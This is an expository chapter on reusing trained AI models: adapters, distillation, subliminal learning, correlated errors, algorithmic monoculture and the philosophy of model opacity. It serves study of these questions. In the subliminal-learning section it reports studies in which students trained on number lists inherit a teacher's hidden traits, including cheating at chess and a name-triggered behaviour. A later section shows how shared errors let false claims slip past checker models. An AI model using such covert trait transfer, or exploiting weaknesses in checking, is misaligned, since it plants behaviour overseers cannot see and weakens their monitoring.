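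Oh and colleagues therefore had to study the rule by experiment, as others study trained models. They found that the outputs without assigned meaning carried information about the near future, such as large rewards and how evenly the agent would spread its probabilities over its actions. These outputs often jumped shortly before a large reward. When the researchers disturbed an agent's later predictions, the targets for its earlier ones changed too, so the rule uses later predictions to correct earlier ones. People had already built this technique, called bootstrapping, into many algorithms by hand. The researchers have published the weights of Disco103, so anyone can read and run the rule, but there is still no clear account of what each of its signals represents.

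## Reusing trained weights and what is inherited with them

AlphaZero's designers reused a learning algorithm from game to game, but not the weights it produced. Developers who work with language models usually reuse weights instead. They take a base model that another organisation has trained, change some or none of its weights, and may never see the learning algorithm that produced it.

A reused learning algorithm carries its inductive bias with it. Reused weights also carry the effects of the data they were trained on, including skills and errors that nobody has listed. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Someone who builds on another company's weights has often not specified how the model learned either.

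### Four ways to build on a trained model

In full fine-tuning, all the original weights, θ₀, can change, while the architecture stays fixed. Information about the new task enters through the training examples. The developer can subtract θ₀ from the final weights to find exactly how much fine-tuning changed each one. But they know about θ₀ only from what its makers have published and tests of the model. Each task also needs its own full copy of the weights, which takes a lot of storage when a model has billions of them.

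Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the old weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for one matrix of weights W₀:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank r, which is small, and α sets how strongly BA is added to W₀. Training changes only A and B. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 weights. An adapter of rank 8 has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. An adapter of rank 1 has 8,192, and every row of BA is then a multiple of A's single row.

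The model again learns the new task from training examples, but W₀ doesn't change, so removing the adapter restores the base model exactly. The adapter is also convenient to study because it contains everything that changed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify some newly acquired traits from the adapter without seeing the training data. This method doesn't help identify traits already present in W₀.

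In prompting with examples, all the weights stay fixed and the developer specifies the new task in the input. For instance, the prompt might contain three customer complaints, each followed by the right department, and then a fourth complaint without one. The developer can read the whole prompt, but if the model runs on another company's servers, they may have no access to its weights and may not know when the company replaces them.

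Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher stays fixed while the student's weights change, and the new task enters through the teacher's outputs. These can be finished text or, if the developer has access to them, the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. For probabilities, a common loss is

−Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v),

where the sum runs over all possible words v, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. It is lowest when the two are equal. Probabilities contain more information than a single answer. If an image classifier gives a photograph 70% for "Weimaraner" and 20% for "Chesapeake Bay retriever", a student can also learn from this that the two breeds look alike. The developer can read all of the student's new training data, even if the teacher's weights are secret.

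### How a model can learn from its prompt

A model can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to its weights, because the weights only determine a function and the examples are part of that function's input.

In a transformer, attention can apply examples from the prompt without changing the weights. Suppose a prompt pairs "red" with 1 and "blue" with 0, then asks about "red". Suppose also that the model has been trained to give each earlier word a score of 3 if it matches the word in question and 0 if it doesn't. Attention raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the matching example gets a share of e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.95. The output is the average of the labels weighted by these shares, which is also about 0.95. If the user swaps the two labels, the output becomes about 0.05, because the internal values change while the weights stay the same.

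The weights in this example hold a small learning algorithm that copies the label of the most similar example. *Meta-Learning General-Purpose Learning Algorithms with Transformers* describes an attempt to produce such algorithms on purpose, by training transformers across many tasks to take in a training set and output predictions for test examples. Nobody specified a loss or an update rule for the learning inside the model. Some of the trained transformers could learn from datasets they had not been trained on, others only memorised, and some failed to learn at all. The switch between these outcomes was abrupt and depended on the model's size, the number of training tasks and the hyperparameters. The memory available for the next prediction, rather than the number of weights, limited the successful models. This makes sense because whatever such a model learns about a new task has to fit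 into its internal values.

A short system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation such as "You love cats," seems to bring out behaviour that a model's weights can already produce. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal values with and without such a prompt. The average difference is a list of numbers called a steering vector, and adding it to the model without the prompt had much the same effect as the prompt. Harder skills may be out of a prompt's reach. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, a task that could not have appeared in its pretraining data. They passed on part of this skill by distillation, but found no system prompt that gave the original model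 a comparable amount.

### A trait passed on through lists of numbers

Reusing a model through distillation can be unsafe even when the developer reads everything that the student learns from. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a student can inherit traits from its teacher that are not visible in the training data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In the main experiment, researchers gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt telling it to love owls. They asked it to continue short lists of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a student on the remaining lists. The student started from the same base model as the teacher but never received the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl much more often than it had before fine-tuning. The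 same thing happened when the teacher's preference came from fine-tuning, and when the training data were computer code or written-out reasoning.

The size of the effect varies widely. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a system prompt to love cats. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

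Cloud and colleagues looked for ordinary explanations, such as hints about the animal in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the language models Cloud and colleagues used as judges could not find any. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, did not reveal the trait either. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, and so did changing the base model. For example, a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

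Another version of the experiment uses handwritten digits instead of language. The teacher and student networks each have ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher, receives only images of random noise, and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated this 100 times. On average, the students classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing, though they had never trained on a digit or a label.

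Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that one small step of gradient descent on the trait moves the teacher's weights by Δ_T. The student then takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, on any inputs whatever. Let J be the table of how fast each output changes with each weight. The two models' outputs differ by about JΔ_T, and with a squared loss the student's step is Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T. Multiplying the two steps together gives

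Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0,

because a sum of squares cannot be negative. So the student never moves against the teacher's direction. Since that direction improved the teacher's performance on the trait, the student's step cannot, to a first approximation, make the student worse at it.

A model with two weights is enough to show how a student can acquire a teacher's trait by training on unrelated outputs. Let the trait be the value of w1, and let the output on unrelated inputs be w1 + w2. The teacher and student both start at (0, 0). Training on the trait moves the teacher to (1, 0), which also raises its unrelated output to 1. The student trains only on that output. Both weights affect it equally, so gradient descent raises both, to (0.5, 0.5). The student now matches the teacher on the unrelated output and has acquired half of the trait.

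If the student's unrelated output were w2 − w1 instead, the same training would move its weights to (−0.5, 0.5), away from the trait. In a deep network, the starting weights determine how each output depends on each weight, so training is not guaranteed to move a student with different starting weights toward the trait.

The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes thousands, so Kitkana and Arora measured the student's updates throughout training. On 78% of steps, the update pointed at least slightly in a direction that improved digit classification, although the average overlap was tiny (a cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). When they removed this component from each update, the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

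The guaranteed quantity can also be zero. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teachers on digits and on pictures of clothing, with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. They trained students to copy only the teacher's ordinary digit outputs, and only on digits. Convolutional networks passed on practically none of the swap. In a narrow, fully connected network, students made the swap about 41% as often as their teacher. Sharing a base therefore makes transfer possible, but the amount depends on the architecture and on which outputs the student copies.

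### How far traits travel

Nief and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest at middling ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison in November but tuned the learning rate separately for every rank. Transfer then fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 instead of peaking in the middle. They could also make a high-rank adapter pick up the trait by penalising large weights or by adding more distinct examples, although both measures normally reduce overfitting and might be expected to block a hidden trait. Feng and colleagues suggest that a tightly constrained update favours a simple change that accounts for many of the number lists at once, and that the teacher's preference is such a change. If they are right, traits spread partly because of the same bias towards simplicity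 that helps models generalise.

Full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent transfer either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent in Pythia, a family of small language models. Pythia comes in versions that differ only in their starting weights or in the order of their pretraining data, so the researchers could test which of these has to match between teacher and student. They counted the students that gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

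| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared base, contrary to what the first experiments suggested. It is usually far weaker without one, although one student in the bottom row rose by 61 points. In the OLMo family, sharing the pretraining text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. Tang and colleagues also found that in Pythia the frequencies of the numbers alone carried 40–92% of the effect. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result that shuffling destroys the effect, though the earlier experiments used larger models that had already had further training for chat.

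Researchers still disagree about what carries the trait inside the model. According to Blank and colleagues, the student learns the teacher's steering vector, and undoing that change in the student's internal values removed more than half of the trait. Hadley and Gultepe found such a vector only when they had steered the teacher with one, not when they had used a system prompt. When they added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another. Noise should have weakened the transfer if the numbers had a hidden meaning, so accidental features of the weights probably play a large part.

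Harmful traits can pass to a student in the same way as a harmless fondness for owls. Dubiński and colleagues trained students on number lists from a teacher that they had steered with a vector to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the vector. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on numbers alone, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with a man's name. Complex skills passed less easily. A student learned to predict the random network's outputs only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities, and even then it explained only 38% of the variation in them, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a straight-line formula.

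*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 30 favourite colours, a student model could pick up a stronger preference for a similar colour than for the teacher's favourite.

### Errors that models share

Models can make the same mistakes without sharing any weights. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random picks.

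In the larger collection, two models with the same base architecture agreed on errors about 8 percentage points more often, and two from the same company about 7 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

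Comparing models with random picks makes their agreement look more significant than it is, because even independent models would favor the more plausible wrong answers. Most of the agreement occurs between models of different makes, so reused weights can explain only part of it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and at about 0.6 between answers from different models. Similar training text and the nature of the questions could both produce this pattern, while mistakes in the answer key explained little of it. Human errors seem to be less correlated. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average error correlation of 0.77 among three leading companies' models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

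Shared errors are a problem when one model checks another's work, because the checker raises no objection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and its checker 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, about 2.9% would. Replacing the checker with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the figure to 2.2%. But if the new checker accepted 8% of false claims instead of 5%, the figure would be back at 2.9%.

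Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that derive a verdict from a model's internal values. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Choosing the models in a group more carefully can reduce its errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well their answers to open-ended prompts compress together. Groups of five models that scored high on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of similar ability. However, a method that picks among the models' answers can't succeed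 when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models failed on 5.2% of one set of mathematics problems, so no such method could score above 94.8%. On a graduate-level science test, at least one of the 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly.

### When everyone adopts the more accurate algorithm

Even an algorithm that is better than every alternative can lead to worse decisions if everyone uses it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argues this using an example of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available. Each firm can rank the candidates independently or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

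Suppose there is one strong candidate and two weak ones. A firm's own evaluator ranks the strong candidate first with a probability of 50%, second with 25% and third with 25%. For the algorithm, these probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%. The order of the two weak candidates is random.

| Rankings in use | Chance that a given firm hires the strong candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
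| Both firms use their own | 40.6% each | 81.3% |
| One firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% with the algorithm, 37.5% without | 85% |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 40% each | 80% |

When the firms use their own rankings, the first to choose misses the strong candidate half the time. The second firm then has a 62.5% chance of hiring that candidate. This is the 50% chance that its ranking puts the strong candidate first, plus half of the 25% chance that it puts them second, because half the time the weak candidate ranked above them has already been hired. The chance that either firm hires the strong candidate is therefore 50% + 0.5 × 62.5% = 81.25%. With a shared ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, so the chance is 60% + 20% = 80%.

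Each firm nevertheless gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. Its chance rises from 40.6% to 47.5% if the other firm uses its own ranking, and from 37.5% to 40% if the other uses the algorithm. So both switch, which leaves each slightly worse off, at 40% instead of 40.6%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about first place, the top candidate on either ranking must be better on average than the runner-up on that ranking. And the firm that chooses second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

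They prove that some more accurate algorithm has this effect, but not that all do. In the example, with the remaining probability always split evenly between second and third place, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the strong candidate first between about 56% and 62.5% of the time. Above that range, both do better by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared algorithm could itself combine many independent rankings. This arrangement did best in its comparisons, followed closely by separate rankings. This is a good reply, but it requires rankings with independent errors, which the language models that Kim and colleagues studied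 would not supply.

Total welfare also does not show what happens to individuals. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so 0.3% is not a sensible target. But if the models misjudge an applicant, applying to more firms helps much less than the number of firms would suggest.

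### Repairing a shared base

A shared base can also make faults easier to correct. If a thousand systems depend on one model and its developer corrects a fault, the correction can reach all of them, whereas a thousand separately trained models might each need their own. The developer also has more chances to hear of a fault, because the users of all these systems are in effect testing the same model.

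How far a repair reaches depends on how each system reuses the base. A system that only sends prompts to the developer's servers gets the new weights at once, although prompts that worked well with the old model may work less well with the new one. For an adapter, adding a repair R to the base gives

W = W₀ + R + (α/r) BA.

The repair is still in the sum, but A and B were trained with W₀ alone, so the combination needs new tests. A fully fine-tuned model is a separate copy, so its owner has to add the repair to it or repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired base. A distilled student may have a different architecture, with nowhere to add R, so its owner would have to repeat the distillation. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can ignore the repair.

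Later training can also undo a repair, since even narrow fine-tuning, for example on insecure code, can change a model's behaviour far outside the task, as Feng and colleagues note. A developer who tests a repaired model under one system prompt can also miss a fault that customers will meet under another. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When asked about the preference, the fine-tuned model mentioned a wolf in 97.9% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default system prompt.

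## What it means to call a learned model opaque

A learned model is opaque when people have no usable account of why it gives its outputs. The researchers who studied subliminal learning could read every weight in a student model and every number it had trained on. They usually still had to ask the model to find out which animal it would name as its favorite, because they had no account of how the weights led to the answer.

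People disagree about how complete such an account has to be and who has to be able to use it, so two experts can agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it is opaque.

### Opaque to whom

Much of the philosophical debate starts from a definition that Paul Humphreys developed for computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a particular time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Roughly, these are the elements that matter to whether the person is justified in relying on the result. The process is essentially opaque to the person if the kind of being they are makes it impossible for them to know all these elements.

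What counts as relevant can differ between people. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs to see and another finds too trivial to matter. Opacity can also end. He writes that the opacity of a simulation would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to the equations that scientists now have to simulate.

The word "all" makes the definition very strict. A program is opaque to someone who understands all but one element of it, just as it is to someone who understands nothing about it. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which is closer to how engineers talk about their systems.

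The definition also treats a very long calculation the same way as a mysterious one. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. Duede and Davey (2024) report in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the program had to check 1,834 basic maps and ran for over a month. Nobody can work through every step by hand, so by Humphreys's definition the process is opaque to everyone. Duede and Davey nevertheless call it transparent, because the program did what Appel and Haken would have done themselves, so they knew at every point which map it was checking and how. If they had trained a neural network to judge the same maps, they could have said which map it was processing but not how it was judging that map.

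Humphreys later put neural networks in their own category. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains that Humphreys called them "representationally opaque" because the computer constructs the internal representations and people cannot easily work out what these refer to. Ratti's example is psychiatry. A psychiatrist who helps design a model can choose to give it the thickness of the brain's cortex, measured from a scan. A network that works directly from the scan's pixels forms its own features, which need not match anything psychiatrists measure.

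### Secrecy, lack of skill and mismatch

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when a company hides its code or weights. The second is lack of skill, as when the code is public but the person who wants to understand it cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning, which adjusts many numbers at once, and the way people reason and look for meaning.

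Distinguishing the sources of opacity matters because they have different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose its weights, and a customer can hire an expert to read them. Neither removes the mismatch, which remains even when an expert has full access to the model. A person whom a bank turns down because of a neural network's score may face all of these obstacles, and the mismatch may remain after the bank discloses the model.

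In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) considers only opacity that affects skilled makers and users, leaving out opacity due to secrecy or lack of skill. She classifies it by what these makers and users don't know.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel calls a system functionally transparent if people can know which algorithm it carries out, meaning the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Human-written programs can fail this test. Climate models, for example, combine many smaller models of clouds, oceans and ice, and programmers add local fixes to make the parts work together. Some of these fixes, called kludges, have no theoretical justification. They can change what the model computes, so it may not carry out the tidy algorithm it appears to follow.

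Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. Creel gives the example of two standard cosmology programs, CLASS and CAMB. When scientists compared the programs' results for the same calculation, they found coding errors that the field had not known about. Scientists had known which algorithm the code was supposed to carry out, but not that the code departed from it.

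Run transparency is knowledge of what happened during one run of a program, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and no one could discover this from the algorithm or the code. Creel also includes some problems with data under run transparency. A program that predicts reoffending from a person's earlier arrests will reproduce any racial bias in who gets arrested. To discover this, people need to know how the data were collected, and the code does not contain that information.

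A researcher who has a neural network's weights and an input can trace the response of every unit and so predict the output. Creel points out that the researcher still wouldn't know how much each unit contributed, or why the network classified an image correctly. She concludes that the network lacks functional transparency. Duede (2022) adds in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that it also lacks structural transparency, because nobody can tell how the weights carry out an algorithm without knowing which algorithm it is.

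Duede's reasoning raises a problem for Creel's claim that each form of transparency can exist without the others. People can know an algorithm without knowing how a program carries it out, as the cosmologists did, but it is hard to see how they could know how a program carries out an algorithm without knowing the algorithm.

### Opacity in the learning itself

Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds of opacity. Prediction opacity means people do not know which real-world patterns the finished model encodes. Learning opacity means they do not understand how the weights develop during training, including why training is fast or slow and what kind of solution it reaches.

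A model and the process that produced it can be opaque separately. For example, a long random search might end in a one-line rule. Anyone could use that rule to explain the predictions, even if nobody could explain why the search ended there.

Learning opacity may seem to contradict Duede and Davey, who write that the procedure for training a network is transparent and that students in a first course often program it themselves. Both descriptions are correct, because a person can know an update rule without knowing what it will do over thousands of steps. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next:

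x(n+1) = 4x(n)(1 − x(n))

A starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.530 at the tenth step, while a starting value of 0.52 gives about 0.996. Anyone can check this on a calculator, but few people could have guessed it from the formula.

According to Stein and Raidl, researchers in such cases lack pragmatic understanding, which is the ability to foresee the main features of a result without calculating it exactly, and to steer the process successfully. They cite an experiment in which a network failed to train when the researchers drew its starting weights from one random distribution, but trained normally with another that differed in a single setting. In a second experiment, changing one training image by an amount too small to see reversed a model's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. There is also feedback between the weights, because the update to each weight depends on the current values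 of the others and changes how they update next.

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity does not come from limited access or limited human ability, and that some of it may be irreducible. The experiments support only the weaker conclusion that researchers currently often cannot foresee these effects. Opacity is also hard to explain without reference to human ability, because Humphreys defines a process as opaque only relative to someone. A person who could compute ten steps of the population formula instantly would not be surprised by its results.

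### Access without understanding

Access is the ability to read and change a model's weights and internal values, whether or not anyone understands them. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) tries to keep both sides of an argument from confusing access with understanding. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose had argued that AI is easy to control, in part by calling AI systems "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes". Byrnes replies with two statements he hopes everyone can accept.

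One statement is about understanding. If a language model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, finding a satisfying, intuitive explanation of why it did not output "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, if an aeroplane tended to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers could probably explain why fairly quickly. The other statement is about access. Anyone who trains a language model can view any of its billions of weights and internal values and use gradient descent to change the weights, which nobody can do with a mouse's brain.

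"Decades" is a guess, and it depends on what would satisfy the person asking. The contrast with the aeroplane is more secure, although Byrnes mentions other products that nobody can readily explain. Some drugs work for reasons that researchers still don't know despite great effort. A breeder who selects cabbages that need less water may get oddly coloured stalks without knowing why.

Researchers can record every internal value of a network and still be unable to explain much of what it does. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar case, an imagined computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of data, but nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature in it without already having those concepts. Researchers do not yet have the equivalent concepts for much of what a network does.

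A model can also be understood without access to its weights. If a company kept the OR perceptron on a locked server but let people query it, four queries would reveal everything it does with inputs of 0 and 1, because there are only four possible combinations. The weights would stay secret, and several different weight settings would fit the answers.

"Black box" and "white box" cause disputes because they can refer to either access or understanding, and Byrnes suggests dropping both terms. In a white-box software test, the tester can see the code. In debates about explaining AI, a black box is often a model whose reasoning people cannot follow. A language model with published weights is a white box in the first sense and a black box in the second. Duede makes the same distinction when he writes that deep networks are "fully transparent" mathematically but largely unintelligible.

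Byrnes's dispute with Pope and Belrose is only partly about definitions. Even if they all accept both statements, they can still disagree about whether being able to read and adjust the weights makes a model easy to control, which depends on what the adjustments achieve.

### Six hard cases

The definitions give different results for some simple systems. The table applies Humphreys's test of whether one person can know every relevant step, Creel's test of whether people know the overall rule, and Byrnes's test of whether somebody could quickly explain a particular output. It assumes an expert who has the complete file and plenty of time.

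| Case | Can one person know every step? | Is the overall rule known? | Is there a quick answer to "why this output?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with a billion rows | Yes, for one output | Yes, in a trivial sense | No |
| Linear formula with 10,000 terms | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Encrypted program | Not without the key | Not without the key | Not without the key |
| Linux kernel | No | Yes, for most parts | Usually |
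| Go network | No | No | No |
| Small network worked out by hand | Yes, for one output | No | No |

A loan application with 30 yes-or-no questions can be filled in 2^30 (1,073,741,824) ways. Suppose a table lists them all, with "approve" or "refuse" beside each. A clerk can find the right row by going through the 30 answers in order, and then copy the decision. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model "simulatable" if a person can go through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The table easily meets this standard, but telling a refused applicant that row 612,044,907 is marked "refuse" does not explain why the application was refused.

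Whether there is more to learn depends on where the entries came from. If someone filled the table by tossing coins, there is no further reason to find. But a table filled by running a neural network on every possible form computes the same function as the network, and is just as hard to explain. So for functional transparency to be worth having, the "high-level rules" in Creel's definition must be more informative than "find the row".

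The linear formula multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by its own weight and adds the results to get a score. Duede borrows two terms from the philosopher John Zerilli. A model is intelligible to the extent that people can interpret the relations between its parts, and fathomable to the extent that a person can grasp straight away how the whole thing works. The formula is intelligible, since anyone can read off how much one more unit of any input would change the score, but it is too long to be fathomable.

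A particular result of the formula may also have no short explanation. Suppose the formula approves any applicant who scores above 0, and for one applicant 5,050 terms each add 1 to the score and 4,950 each subtract 1. The total is 100. Removing any one of the positive terms would leave 99, so no single term is the reason for the approval. For another applicant, one very large term might determine the result, and the explanation would be short.

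Even a readable weight can mislead. If two inputs always have the same value, 5x1 − 4x2 gives the same score as 0.5x1 + 0.5x2. If both inputs record income, the weight of −4 does not mean that a higher income lowers the score. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) distinguishes interpreting how a model reaches its outputs from interpreting what it shows about the world. The formula makes clear how the model reaches its outputs, but it may still have prediction opacity as Stein and Raidl define it, because their definition is about real-world patterns.

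Someone who has an encrypted program but not the key cannot tell what it does, although its author may understand it completely. This is what Burrell calls secrecy, which Creel's account leaves out. For Humphreys, the program is opaque to the person without the key, but not essentially so, because having the key would change that. An engineer who decrypts the program gets code that another person wrote to be read, whereas decrypting a neural network's weights does not remove their mismatch with human reasoning.

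The Linux kernel, the central part of the operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code. Reading 30 million lines at ten seconds each would take about nine and a half years without sleep, and the code would have changed in the meantime. The kernel is therefore opaque to any one person by Humphreys's definition. Byrnes, however, uses it as an example of a system that is not opaque. If the kernel reliably does something, the people who work on the source code can usually explain why, often in minutes. Bugs that take many person-years to understand exist but are rare.

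The two verdicts differ because of what each explanation has to cover. A person can explain one behaviour of the kernel without knowing all of it, because its programmers divided it into parts with known purposes, and different people know different parts. But it is risky to rely on this too much, because errors can survive in human-written code that many experts use, as Creel's cosmology example shows.

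When AlphaZero plays Go, it chooses moves using a search program that people wrote. A log can show which moves the search considered and how highly it rated them, so it is true to say that AlphaZero chose a move because the search favoured it. But there is no ready explanation for why the network rated the resulting positions so highly. The network is opaque in both the functional and the structural sense, even though an engineer can record every number from a run. Whether "AlphaZero" is opaque depends partly on whether the name refers to the network or to the whole program.

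A person could run Fleuret's digit network by hand. The network applies many of its 105,506 adjustable numbers at several places in an image, so classifying one image takes about 1.3 million multiplications. At ten seconds each, a person who never stopped would need about five months. At the same pace, a language model with a billion weights would take more than 300 years for each word fragment. If the digit network's answer were 7, the person would know every step that led to it and have a complete record of the run. But if someone asked what makes the image a 7, they could only point to the arithmetic, and to find out what a slightly different image would give, they would have to start again.

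Humphreys had earlier suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel disagrees, and the digit network is evidence for her view. She also observes that following one path through a program reveals little about the others. For example, an input that produces an immediate error message is easy to trace in almost any program, however obscure the rest is.

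How much a model's opacity matters depends on what people want to do with its output. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a connection between two kinds of properties of knots. They trained a network to predict one from the other, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then measured how much each input affected its accuracy and used the three that stood out to form a conjecture. They did not need to know how the network worked, because a proof of the conjecture would not rely on the network. If a company refuses someone a contract because of a model's output, that person has no such proof to rely on.

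### What a refused customer can ask for

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), there were clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, since it indicated that her credit standing was very good, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay.

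An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the agency should hand over the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, for checking. The Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required.

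The Court of Justice held that the customer has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand so that she can give her view and contest the decision. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step. A company would therefore not comply by giving her the 10,000-term formula or a record of every multiplication in a neural network, even though that information would be complete.

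According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must instead give the customer enough information to understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could also be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

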